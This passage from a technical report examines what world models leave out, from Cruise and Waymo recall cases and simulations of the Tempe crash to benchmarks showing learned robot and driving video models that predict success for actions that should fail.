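The rear section was in plain view and slowing. Cruise explains in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* that the car reacted to the predicted movement of the front section instead of the actual movement of the rear. A cruder model that treated the rear section as an ordinary vehicle would probably have braked in time. The model lacked a rule for dropping an old prediction about the front section, which it could no longer see, when the movement of the rear section contradicted it.

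Cruise stressed that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a human driver and had never had another collision of this kind. But the faulty code had been in use only since January 12, about ten weeks, so most of those miles were probably driven without it. Cruise's simulations are better evidence. They showed that similar collisions were very unlikely even in nearly identical conditions, though Cruise ran them after the crash had shown its engineers what to look for. The company updated all its cars within two days.

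Neither document specifies whether the faulty part was hand-written or learned, and Cruise marked the cause "not reported" in the recall report. A network trained to predict jointed vehicles could have made this mistake, even though an assumption about connected sections sounds like something an engineer wrote.

In the Waymo case, on December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was in the middle turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane beside it. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the fault to an incorrect prediction of how the towed vehicle would move.

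Such a pickup is hard to predict because it may not follow the truck as an ordinary trailer would. A trailer straightens out behind the vehicle that pulls it, because its wheels roll only in the direction the trailer points. A pickup towed backwards has its steerable wheels at the far end. If those wheels are turned, the pickup settles and stays at an angle where they roll parallel to the road. With the wheels turned by 20 degrees and their axle 3.5 metres from the hitch, the axle runs about 1.2 metres to one side of the truck's path. A rule written for trailers would keep predicting that the pickup was about to swing back into line. Waymo published neither the path its software predicted nor what it changed, so it is unknown whether the software made this error. The company updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles between December 20 and January 12.

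The second collision illustrates how a rare omission can cause a crash each time the same situation comes up. Two cars that run the same software are likely to misjudge a strange vehicle in the same way, while two human drivers may misjudge it differently, or one may judge it correctly.

### What the recall filings reveal

Recall filings describe in some detail what a car did but reveal little about the model behind it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is one of the more informative. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, the software then determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Police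 issued 12 citations, and no collisions occurred. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, so neither it nor the new predictions would have looked wrong in isolation. Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped for the school bus takes precedence. It did not disclose whether the new prediction method was a neural network.

The two recalls that Waymo filed in May and June 2026 reveal even less. In April an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The software therefore represented the water, at least in perception. The model may have failed to predict what deep water does to a car, or a decision rule may have told the car to slow down when it should have stopped. Either hand-written or learned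 software could produce this behaviour, and Waymo left the field for the cause empty.

The June recall concerned closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars in Phoenix that drove past signs closing a ramp in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area that drove between cones into closed lanes on May 18. Waymo says the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a fault in how the software ranks dangers, and the second is a fault in perception or in the map. Waymo doesn't say which fault occurred in which car, and the report's field for the cause is again empty. The public record therefore doesn't show what kind of model was at fault in either recall, or whether a world model was at fault.

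Waymo's fix for the construction zones improved both recognition and ranking, and every driverless car had it by June 29. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, all without collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November, Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars over closed lanes. It issued a second recall because cars had failed to stay stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand. The eleven incidents suggest that the June update worked better in situations Waymo had already encountered than in closed lanes generally.

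Waymo first responded to both the floods and the closed lanes by restricting where its cars could drive. It used weather limits and map changes for the floods, and took the cars off freeways for the closed lanes. This remedy is crude but sound when engineers have identified an omission and not yet fixed it, because a car doesn't need a model of a situation it never enters.

### Traffic that cannot react

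A driving simulator has to model the car, its sensors and the surrounding traffic. Engineers can script the traffic, for example by having a pedestrian walk in a straight line at constant speed. They can also replay traffic that a real car recorded, which guarantees realistic movements. But the recorded road users will repeat those movements whatever the simulated car does.

Chen, Koltun and Krähenbühl (2021), in *Learning to drive from a world on rails*, turned this limitation into a declared assumption. They split the state of the scene into the car they control ("ego") and everything else ("world"), and let each develop separately:

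$$L^{ego}_{t+1} = T^{ego}(L^{ego}_t, a_t), \qquad L^{world}_{t+1} = T^{world}(L^{world}_t).$$

The action $a_t$ appears only in the first equation, so nothing the car does can change the second, and $T^{world}$ amounts to playing back the recording. $T^{ego}$ is a standard simplified model of a car with one front and one rear wheel, whose dimensions and response to the steering, throttle and brake were fitted from data. In this report's terms, the whole model is hand-built, with fitted parameters and recorded traffic.

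Leaving out other cars' reactions makes the computation far easier. Chen and colleagues divided the car's surroundings into 96 by 96 squares, each a third of a metre wide, and used four speed ranges and five heading ranges, which gives 184,320 possible states at each moment. For each state, they calculated how well each of 28 actions would turn out, working backwards from the end of the recording. They then trained a network to choose good actions using camera images and the car's speed. If one other car could react and were described by the same grid, the number of states would be squared, to about 34 billion.

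Chen and colleagues write that their assumption "clearly does not hold, neither in a simulator nor in the real world". Yet in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, their policy scored 25% higher than the previous leader while using a fortieth of the training data. It also beat policies trained with a model of the full scene. This is probably because the finished policy picks a new action for every image, so it can respond when a car brakes even if its training never showed that its own actions can make other cars brake. These results come from simulated traffic and don't show how the policy would do among human drivers.

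Replayed traffic is a bigger problem when engineers use it to judge whether an action is safe. Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 15 metres per second with another car 20 metres behind it, and it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, stopping after 22.5 metres. In the recording nobody braked, so the replayed car behind carries on at 15 metres per second and hits it within three seconds. A real driver who braked equally hard would stop five metres short if they reacted after one second, but would hit the car if they took a second and a half. The outcome depends on the other driver's reaction, which a replay does not model.

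The replay is too pessimistic in this example, but it can also be too optimistic. If another driver slowed down to let the recording car merge, the replayed driver slows down at that moment no matter how aggressively the policy merges. A policy trained on such recordings can learn to rely on gaps that other drivers opened in response to the recording car's polite driving.

The NTSB lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind. The NTSB does not report how often the test car had done something unexpected just before. Researchers cannot find out from replayed traffic, because the drivers in it cannot respond to the test car. Networks trained on driving logs can predict drivers' reactions, though they also have gaps.

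### Simulating the Tempe crash

Uber and Volvo both simulated the Tempe crash afterwards, but they simplified it in different ways. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018. The new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before impact.

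Until the simulated car first brakes, the replay matches reality, because the car is where the real one was and its sensors receive the same data. After that, the recording shows the road from places the simulated car would not have reached yet. This hardly matters here, because the car was about 88 metres away and needed only about 42 to stop, even under the old braking limits. Uber's conclusion that the new software would have prevented the crash therefore does not depend on how the woman would have reacted. The simulation does not show how the software would handle a different pedestrian, because Uber's engineers already knew about this one when they changed the software.

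Volvo ran simulations to test whether its emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have helped. Its engineers scripted 20 versions of the woman's walk, varying her speed and angle but keeping her path straight and her pace constant. They assumed ideal sensors that detected her as soon as she was fully in view of the radar and the camera, 50 metres away. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. In the 17, it did not have to stop, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

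Assuming perfect sensors is optimistic for a dark road, and a physical test can check that assumption. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, re-created the crash on a closed course with the same model of Volvo, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it, which broadly agrees with Volvo's simulation.

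The agreement is encouraging but coarse. It covers one scenario, and the NTSB gives no count of hits and misses on the track to compare with Volvo's 17 out of 20. Tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, support the simulation less directly. In those tests, a different Volvo with the same generation of braking technology avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 miles per hour, but the car in Tempe was doing about 44 when Volvo's system would have had to detect the pedestrian. The system was designed to protect pedestrians at up to 43 miles per hour, so the simulation tested it at the limit of its abilities. At that limit, a small delay in detection can turn a near miss into a collision, and a simulation with ideal sensors cannot estimate how often such delays occur.

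## What do learned video world models leave out in robotics?

A video world model has no hand-written rules, so its gaps depend on what the recordings contain and what the training rewards. Several groups tested such models on robot tasks in 2026. The models generally reproduced the robot's movements much better than the effects of those movements on objects, and many predicted success for actions that should fail.

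### How a video model learns from recordings

The training data are clips of a robot at work, each with its camera images and the robot's movements or motor commands. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Happy Path*, describe a common training method called flow matching. An encoder first compresses the future images of a clip into an array of numbers, $z_0$. The training program then mixes this array with random noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and asks the network to separate the two. Apart from a weight that depends on the noise level, the loss is

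$$z_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,z_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \text{mean}\big[\big(v_\theta(z_\sigma, \sigma, I_0, a) - (\epsilon - z_0)\big)^2\big].$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives the noisy array, the noise level, the first image $I_0$ and the actions $a$. It learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$, the direction from the real clip to the noise. The loss is an average over the whole picture, so it gives little weight to a small object such as a slipping peach. To generate a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and takes a few dozen small steps opposite to the predicted direction. The result should fit the first image and the actions.

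In the *WorldFailBench* set-up (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), DreamDojo, a robot world model pretrained on videos of people, generates video in clips of 12 images. At five images per second, each clip lasts 2.4 seconds. A two-minute rollout chains 50 clips, each starting from the last image of the one before.

### Why successful demonstrations lead to predictions of success

Most robot recordings show skilled operators completing a task. They include few failed attempts, partly because many teams filter failures out. This *survivorship bias* in the data also affects driving recordings, which contain few crashes.

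Suppose every clip that starts with a gripper above a peach ends with the peach in the air. A network that always shows a lifted peach then predicts every recorded outcome correctly, even if the hand commands don't affect that part of its output. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) formalises this argument. If the data contain only one action for each starting situation, a model can fit all the outcomes without learning what other actions would have done.

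Recordings contain thousands of different arm movements, and each command visibly affects the arm. The network therefore gets plenty of evidence that commands move the arm, but very little that the arm can move and leave the object behind.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, express the idea as a product of two factors:

$$p_W(\hat v \mid o_0, a) \;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(\hat v \mid o_0)\; p_{\text{residual}}(\hat v \mid o_0, a).$$

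Here $\hat v$ is the predicted video, $o_0$ the first image and $a$ the action sequence. The first factor is the *scene prior*, which describes what usually happens in a scene that looks like this. The second is an action-dependent residual, which raises or lowers the probability of each video according to the actions. One can write any action-conditioned model this way, so the formula by itself is not an explanation. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that training on successes makes the prior strong and leaves the residual weak.

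In an invented example of how this could work, the prior gives the lifted peach a probability of 99% and the dropped peach 1%. The hand then opens too early, and the residual favours the drop by 20 to 1. The weights are 0.99 for the lift and 0.01 × 20 = 0.20 for the drop, so the model still gives a successful lift an 83% probability. With a prior of 60% to 40%, the same evidence from the commands would reduce the probability of a lift to 7%.

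*Optimism bias* is the resulting fault of the model. In the definition of Yang and colleagues, it is

$$OB = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(\hat v^-)\;\big|\;Y(v^{*-}) = 0\,\big],$$

where $\hat v^-$ is the predicted video for an action sequence that should fail, $v^{*-}$ is what happens in reality, and $Y$ is 1 if a video shows success and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of failing action sequences for which the model predicts success. A model that predicted failure for everything would have an optimism bias of zero, so the number means little without a second one for successful actions.

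### Commands that should fail

To measure the bias, Yang and colleagues altered the commands in recorded robot tasks, such as putting an apple in a crate. They used six alterations: halving the grip strength, opening the hand partway through the carry, running the hand's commands ahead of the arm's, shaking the arms during contact, tilting the wrists by 46 degrees, and enlarging the arm's approach movement by 30% so that it overshot the object. They applied three of the six to each task and kept the first image the same.

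They tested 12 model configurations. Six received the altered motor commands as numbers, and the other six received a sentence describing the failure. The last column gives failure preservation, which is 100% minus the optimism bias.

| Model | Input | Tasks completed with normal input | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | Commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 14B | Commands | 18% | 12.8% |
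| DreamDojo-GR1 2B | Commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 14B | Commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 2B | Commands | 68% | 17.5% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1 14B | Text | 76% | 30.8% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Wan 2.2 5B | Text | 92% | 56.4% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| WanX | Text | 70% | 46.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

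(2B and 14B stand for two and 14 billion parameters. "GR1" marks models with further training on recordings of the GR-1, a humanoid robot.)

The models that received commands did worst. DreamDojo-GR1 14B showed a completed task 92% of the time with normal commands, but preserved only about one failure in eight. The text-based models had an easier task because their prompts specified the fault. The prompt for an early release, for example, described the robot letting go of the apple before it reached the crate. Even so, Kling 3.0 Omni preserved only about a third of the failures.

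These scores are less precise than they look. All but one match whole numbers of clips out of 39, so one clip probably counts for about 2.6 points. An automatic judge compared late images from the normal and the altered prediction, and counted the model as biased if the object was in roughly the same place in both. This measures whether the alteration changed the prediction, not quite whether the model predicted success. A model that fails the task in the same way both times counts as biased, and one that fails differently each time counts as preserving failure. DreamDojo 2B completed only 14% of its tasks with normal commands, so successes that correctly turned into failures can hardly account for its 48.7% score.

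In a pilot study with about 30 clips per model, human annotators assessed the two questions separately. They judged that 83.3% of DreamDojo 2B's clips showed at least mild bias, meaning that the alteration changed too little, and that 60.0% showed false success. The figures were 62.1% and 37.9% for Happy Horse, and 3.4% and zero for Wan 2.1. (The paper prints two conflicting sets of bias rates for the pilot. These come from its breakdown of the human labels, which also matches the text.) False success was therefore common in two of the three models, though less common than the comparison of images suggests.

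Another doubt is whether every altered command would fail under correct physics, as Yang and colleagues assume. Xu and colleagues applied the same kinds of alteration, at several strengths, to another robot's commands and ran every altered sequence in a simulator. In the set of tasks they studied most closely, 484 of the altered sequences in their test collection failed and 1,196 still succeeded. Their collection included mild alterations, so the proportion doesn't carry over, but some of the predictions that count as optimistic in the earlier benchmark may be right.

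Their own test avoids this problem because it counts only sequences that failed when executed. They tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images along with a score for eventual success. After further training on the official data, it gave 80% of the failing sequences a score above one half. It scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 49.5% of the time, so it distinguished the two no better than chance.

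### The arm is right and the object is wrong

To compare a model with reality, researchers need recordings of real failures. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 335 test recordings of two robots and of human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain many attempts. In the recordings made by human operators, about 40% of the attempts fail. Each of seven models received the first image and the recorded actions, and generated the rest of the video. Since the real robot carried out the same actions from the same start, the recording shows what the model should have predicted.

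Two of the scores measure movement and outcome separately. *Spatial alignment* measures how close the arm and the objects stay to their recorded positions. *Physical correctness* is the share of statements about the result, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", that hold in the generated image at the end of an attempt. On full recordings of the AgiBot G2, a two-armed robot, the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, scored 73.5 out of 100 for alignment and 60.3 for correctness. The scales differ, so the 13-point gap has no exact meaning. A hypothetical model that showed every attempt fully succeeding would score roughly 60 for correctness, because about 60% of the attempts succeeded. GE-Sim 2.0 may make quite different mistakes, but it is no more accurate by this measure.

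A more direct comparison uses the same scale for the arm and the object. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3, a model from NVIDIA, scored 89.4 for arm alignment and 45.4 for object alignment. IRASim, an older model, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Duan and colleagues found that object alignment scored lower in every model, on both robots and with human hands.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they compared five pretrained models with a baseline that just repeats the first image. The test clips were recordings of simulated grasps, many of them slightly misplaced or mistimed. The best model's error in object motion was only 10.4% lower than the baseline's, and two models did worse. The generated objects tended to stay near their starting positions even when the objects in the simulator had been pushed or turned. The models had not trained on this simulator, which probably made the test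 harder. But unfamiliar images cannot be the whole explanation, because in the same clips Cosmos 3 Nano cut the error by 38% for the gripper and only 3% for the objects.

The models can also wrongly show a failure. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, the generated arm follows the real one closely, but the drawer stays open, although the real robot closed it. The benchmark's overall scores combine successful and failed attempts, so they measure how often the generated outcome is wrong, but not how often it shows success when the real robot failed.

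Long rollouts add another kind of error. Cosmos 3's combined score on the AgiBot robot was 54.0 over the first 30 seconds and 26.6 over the whole recording. Most of the loss was in spatial alignment, which fell from 67.4 to 25.3, while physical correctness fell from 53.1 to 33.4. GE-Sim's combined score fell much less, from 73.9 to 63.3. It receives the planned gripper position as a map aligned with the image, which may help, but it had also trained on an earlier AgiBot robot. Its lead over the next model in the first 30 seconds was 19.9 points on the AgiBot robot and 6.8 on the other robot. Small errors add up in any rollout, so this kind of decline is not itself an omission, but it makes omissions harder to identify. After a minute, an object may be in the wrong place because of a missing effect or because of accumulated drift.

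### Objects that hover

A camera does not record weight or grip force, so a network has to infer from the images that something must hold an object up. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 video models make this inference. The models received a first image and an instruction in words but no motor commands, so the test covers the physics of the video, not its response to a particular action.

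A separate network, trained on more than 12,000 human ratings, checked each video for six kinds of physical error. All 13 models scored lowest on *contact causality* (whether objects move only when something acts on them) and *support and motion* (whether they stay up, fall and stop as they should). In typical errors, a cup rises while the gripper closes on empty air, or an object hovers after the gripper has let go. Kling 3.0 passed these two checks in about 85% of videos and the other four in at least 93%. The weakest model passed these two in fewer than 10%.

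The two low scores probably amount to one finding. They differ by less than one percentage point in every model, which suggests that the checking network hardly distinguishes between the two checks. Its results on these checks also match human ratings less often than on any other physical check, at 69.5% and 65.8% in a test set with about equal numbers of good and bad examples. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but a weakness found in all 13 models is unlikely to be caused by scoring errors alone.

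Learned video world models can get free fall wrong. Annotators for Yang and colleagues watched 90 clips in which DreamDojo 14B showed bananas, bottles and other objects falling freely. In 54 of them, the object floated or did not speed up as it should. None of the clips given an overall grade received the highest one. This is the clearest contrast with hand-built simulators, which have the law of free fall written into them. A video model has to learn the rate of acceleration from images, and its training never checks that rate directly.

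### How a policy fails inside the model

The action sequences so far came from recordings. When engineers evaluate a policy in a video model, the two run in a *closed loop*. The policy chooses an action based on the generated image, and the model generates the next image based on that action. Even if success rates in the model correlate with real ones, the policy may fail in the model for different reasons than in the real world.

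Zhang and colleagues tested this with seven models, after training them further on expert demonstrations. Their largest comparison uses 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots, with five policies and 50 runs for each combination. Experts sorted the failures into *planning failures*, such as reaching for the wrong object, and *execution failures*, such as dropping the right one. The researchers then compared how often each type occurred in the simulator and in the video model. The rates differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points for the best model and 33.5 for the worst. Running the simulator a second time gave a difference of 6.1 points, so chance explains only part of the error.

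A policy can also fail at a different step in a video model than in a simulator. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing a block in 16%. In the video model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would spend time improving how the policy places blocks, when grasping the small block was the bigger problem.

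The last part of the benchmark tests for sharp changes in reliability. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and looked for neighbouring conditions where the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points. They selected 60 such pairs in the RoboTwin simulator, measured the success rates again with fresh runs, and repeated the test in each video model. In the simulator, one policy picked up a bottle in every run when it was turned by 60 degrees and in none when it was turned by 80. Two video models predicted a drop of only 20 points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that the policy would do better.

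The models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%), partly because of how the test was designed. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with large changes, and no model can overstate a change from 100% to 0%. Any model that responds weakly or erratically to the scene would understate most of these changes. The 420 comparisons also use the same 60 pairs, so they are not independent. The direction of the change is a fairer test. Even the best model for each type of change picked the less reliable condition in only 59% to 76% of cases, while repeated runs of the simulator agreed in 95% to 100%.

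A video model can also understate the effect of a change by predicting failure both before and after it, as happened in LIBERO, a second simulator in the benchmark. When a book was turned from 40 to 50 degrees, the policy's success rate fell from 100% to 70%, but three video models predicted 0% at both angles. In another LIBERO task, the three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 18% to 36% of runs, while DreamDojo predicted failure in 98% to 100%. Some of these excess predicted failures may occur because the policy acts on images the model generates, and a distorted image may lead it to take a bad action.

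All the tests of sharp changes use a simulator as the reference, so they can show whether a network learns how success depends on the scene under fixed, hand-written rules, but not where the limits lie in the real world. LIBERO runs on MuJoCo, whose soft contacts are only an approximation, so a real book might become difficult at a different angle, or more gradually. A video model whose predictions differed from the simulator's could even be closer to reality, but that is unlikely here because the models' further training used expert data for the same platforms and gave them no basis for correcting the simulators' physics. The results are good evidence of a weakness in learning, but they don't reliably indicate how large the error would be on a real robot.

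Failure types were also compared with 400 real runs on a G1 humanoid, across two tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. The average error in the frequencies of failure types ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 percentage points across six models. This suggests that the mismatch in failure types is not just a product of the simulators, though there was no repeated set of runs to show how much of the error is chance.

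### Do larger models do better?

Larger models produce better pictures and, in some tests, better physics. In Chu and colleagues' ratings, 79% of videos from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 passed the check on support and motion, compared with 56% from the 5-billion-parameter version, though the two differ in more than size. DreamDojo's score for keeping an object's shape, size and colour stable rose from 21.3 for its small version to 38.7 for its large one.

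Larger models did not seem to respond better to failing actions. In all three pairs of command-driven models that Yang and colleagues tested, the larger one preserved fewer failures. With about 39 clips each, only the difference between the two original DreamDojo models is large enough to take seriously, and the smaller of these rarely completed its tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured three sizes of Cosmos 3 and found that larger versions produced images more similar to the recordings, but the smallest version had the lowest error in object motion.

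This fits the missing-data explanation. A larger network can reproduce its recordings more exactly, but if they rarely show a peach slipping, neither extra parameters nor more training on successes will supply the missing examples. After further training on the GR-1 recordings, DreamDojo 2B's task completion rate rose from 14% to 92%, while its failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%.

### Does failure data help?

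Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that training on more varied actions makes video world models less optimistic about actions that fail. They took successful demonstrations, altered the actions from some point on, ran the altered sequences, and recorded whether they failed. The new data show different actions from the same starting situation, which ordinary demonstrations lack. With this training, the share of failing sequences that got an optimistic score fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In a test with a real robot arm picking up a cup, the original model's predicted final image looked more like success than failure for 27 of 30 failing sequences, compared with 10 and 12 of 30 for two retrained models.

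The kind of failure in the training data mattered a great deal. Xu and colleagues also trained a model on new failures produced by a policy, with the same number of failures and the same amount of training. Its scores for successful and failing actions differed by an average of 0.014, compared with 0.124 for the model trained on altered demonstrations. A policy's own failures often begin in situations where the data contain no success to compare them with, so a network may learn to recognise an unpromising scene without learning which action causes failure in a promising one.

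Retraining raised the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly scored as failures from 31% to 38%. It also did not work on LIBERO-10, a set of longer tasks from which Xu and colleagues took no altered demonstrations. The retrained model gave an optimistic score to only 2.5% of failing sequences there, but it also scored 99.4% of the successful ones as failures, as the model had done before retraining.

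Including some failures in the training data is not enough either. The models Duan and colleagues tested had trained on AgiBot recordings in which about 20% of the attempts failed or were clumsy, and the models still scored between 33 and 60 for physical correctness over full recordings. The failures may have helped, but no version trained without them exists for comparison.

Real failures are slow to collect and can break things, so Zhao and colleagues produced failures in a hand-built simulator. They shifted, turned or mistimed successful grasps and recorded over 62,000 simulated attempts. They also added two training objectives. One gives the region around the object its own weight in the loss, and the other makes the network follow points on the object's surface. Together, the recordings and objectives cut Cosmos 3 Nano's error in object motion by 28.2%. Training on the recordings alone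 cut it by about 25%.

Some of that gain probably reflects familiarity with the simulator's images, because the error fell more on clips without failures (37%) than on clips with them (21%). But in a controlled comparison, adding training clips in which the gripper closes without securing the object cut the error on such contacts by 18%. Clips of successful holding were still the best training for keeping a held object steady. The method backfired for DreamDojo, raising its object error by about a fifth even though its gripper error fell by a fifth.

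A network that learns failures from a simulator also learns the simulator's contact model, including any friction value that makes up for missing physics. In a test on 300 recordings of real failures, Cosmos 3 Nano's images became slightly more similar to the recorded ones, by 0.68 decibels. The test was too coarse to detect errors learned from the contact model, because its score covers the whole picture and does not separate the object's motion from the background.

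## What do learned driving world models leave out?

Video world models for driving learn in much the same way as those for robot arms, from camera recordings paired with the vehicle's movements. The recordings come mostly from careful drivers on public roads, so they contain a lot of ordinary traffic and very few collisions.

### Why recorded dangers end safely

Even the dangerous moments in driving logs nearly always end without a collision. When a van pulls out in front of the recording car, the driver brakes, and in a test vehicle the safety operator takes over if the software does not. A network trained on these logs therefore gets many examples of vans pulling out, but very few in which the vehicles collide. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the effects of this survivorship bias in *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026).

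Recording more driving of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 cases of a car braking hard ahead, and the driver behind stops in time in 999 of them. Ten times as much driving would add a few more crashes and about 9,000 more safe stops. The training data would still contain very little evidence about what happens if the driver behind keeps going, which a planner needs to decide whether to brake. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, call this an action-coverage gap, because a policy under test may choose actions that the recorded drivers did not take.

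A driving model can produce more realistic video than another and still be worse at following commanded movements. Oefinger and colleagues tested two models, Vista and Epona, and the one that ranked higher for video quality ranked lower for following the commands.

### One hundred real accidents

The Wisconsin team took 100 dashcam recordings in which the car with the camera was in an accident. They gave each model a single image from shortly before the crash and the path the car actually took, and had it generate about four seconds of video. They gave the models no information about how other road users would move. The researchers labelled each video by hand as showing a collision or not, without knowing which model had made it.

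They compared Vista and GEM, two publicly released driving models, with their own *neutral world model*. They built it by training a general video generator on ordinary city driving from the nuScenes dataset and accident videos from MM-AU, a dashcam collection. Crash clips made up 41% of the training examples. The training also gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users.

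| Share of videos that showed a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident scenes, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Uneventful clips from the accident collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Ordinary driving from nuScenes | At most 1% | At most 1% | At most 1% |

Vista and GEM predicted more of the collisions when the starting image came from half a second before impact rather than 2 seconds before, but they still missed about nine in ten.

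The researchers sorted the missed collisions by how the car avoided them. Most often, the car did not follow the path given to the model as input, for example because it stopped. In many other videos, the gap between the vehicles never closed, because both moved at the same speed or the scene froze. Together, these two outcomes account for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for both Vista and GEM. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded out of the picture. In one scene, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide, but Vista made the van vanish and GEM stopped the car.

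The departures from the path are particularly harmful to a planner. When the planner uses the model to predict what will happen if the car keeps going, the model may return a video of the car stopping, and the planner will judge the dangerous action by the result of a safe one. The frozen scenes are weaker evidence of optimism, because that category also includes videos whose picture quality broke down.

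The gap between 12% and 86% is far too large to be chance, but the set-up probably favoured the neutral model. It was trained on footage from the same collection as the test scenes, though not on the same videos. The path data may also have helped it. Each model gets the car's path as four points, the first about 0.8 seconds into the clip, so when the clip starts half a second before impact, all four points describe how the car moved after the crash. A network trained on accidents could have learned that a sudden stop indicates a collision, while Vista and GEM could not have learned this. The researchers smoothed the paths, which weakens this signal but may not remove it.

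The single starting image also doesn't show how fast the other vehicles are moving, so a network has to guess their speeds from what is usual in its training data. For Vista and GEM, guessing that the car ahead will keep pace is sensible in ordinary traffic but disastrous here.

The false-collision test shows that the neutral model doesn't predict a crash for every dashcam clip. But the uneventful clips come from well before each accident, so a model that predicted a crash in every dangerous-looking scene would do well on both the accidents and the uneventful clips. Testing on near misses would identify such a model, but the study has no separate test on them.

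The false-collision rates are also imprecise. The 8% is 4 videos out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Even a 1% rate would be too high for some uses. If 1 manoeuvre in 10,000 really ends in a crash, a model that wrongly predicts a crash in 1 of every 100 safe ones overstates the danger about a hundredfold. It could still help a planner compare two actions, but engineers could not use it to estimate how often a car will crash.

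The researchers tested Vista, from 2024, and GEM, from 2025, and generated only one video per model and scene. They did not test newer models such as NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, so the study shows how training on safe logs affected these two models, but not how the best current model would perform.

### Choosing between two plans

The same team tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They used NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a driving plan from 0 to 1 for safety, progress and comfort, using recorded traffic. They picked 200 scenes in which two driving policies disagreed, with one plan scoring above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Each world model generated a video for each plan, and a formula chose between them:

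$$R = S \cdot \frac{5T + 5P + 2C}{12}.$$

Here $T$ rewards keeping clear of other road users, $P$ rewards appropriate progress and $C$ rewards comfort. The safety factor $S$ is 1 unless the car comes within half a metre of someone in the video. If that happens after $t$ seconds, $S$ drops to $t/8$, so coming that close after one second removes seven eighths of the score.

A model that misses a danger distorts this score in two ways. It gives the dangerous plan no safety penalty, and it changes what counts as appropriate progress. The formula rewards slowing down only when the model predicts a conflict if the car keeps going. Otherwise it rewards moving forward, so a plan that brakes scores lower on progress.

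Plans chosen with Vista scored 0.637 on average, and plans chosen with the neutral model scored 0.783. Always choosing the better plan would have scored 0.959, and choosing at random would have scored between about 0.48 and 0.58, depending on how bad the failing plans were. Judging from these averages, the neutral model picked the better plan roughly 77% to 82% of the time, and Vista roughly 58% to 66%. The driving policies produced the plans before anything happened, so the planned paths can't reveal a crash, as the paths in the accident recordings might. This result is therefore better evidence for the method than the result from the accident recordings, although NAVSIM's recorded traffic cannot react to the plan.

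The team also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that someone pulled across its path on a cart. They ran six trials, with and without snow, and the dummy sometimes emerged from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial they selected five images taken before the crossing, while the human driver kept going, and five taken while the driver slowed for the dummy. The world models had to choose between continuing and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

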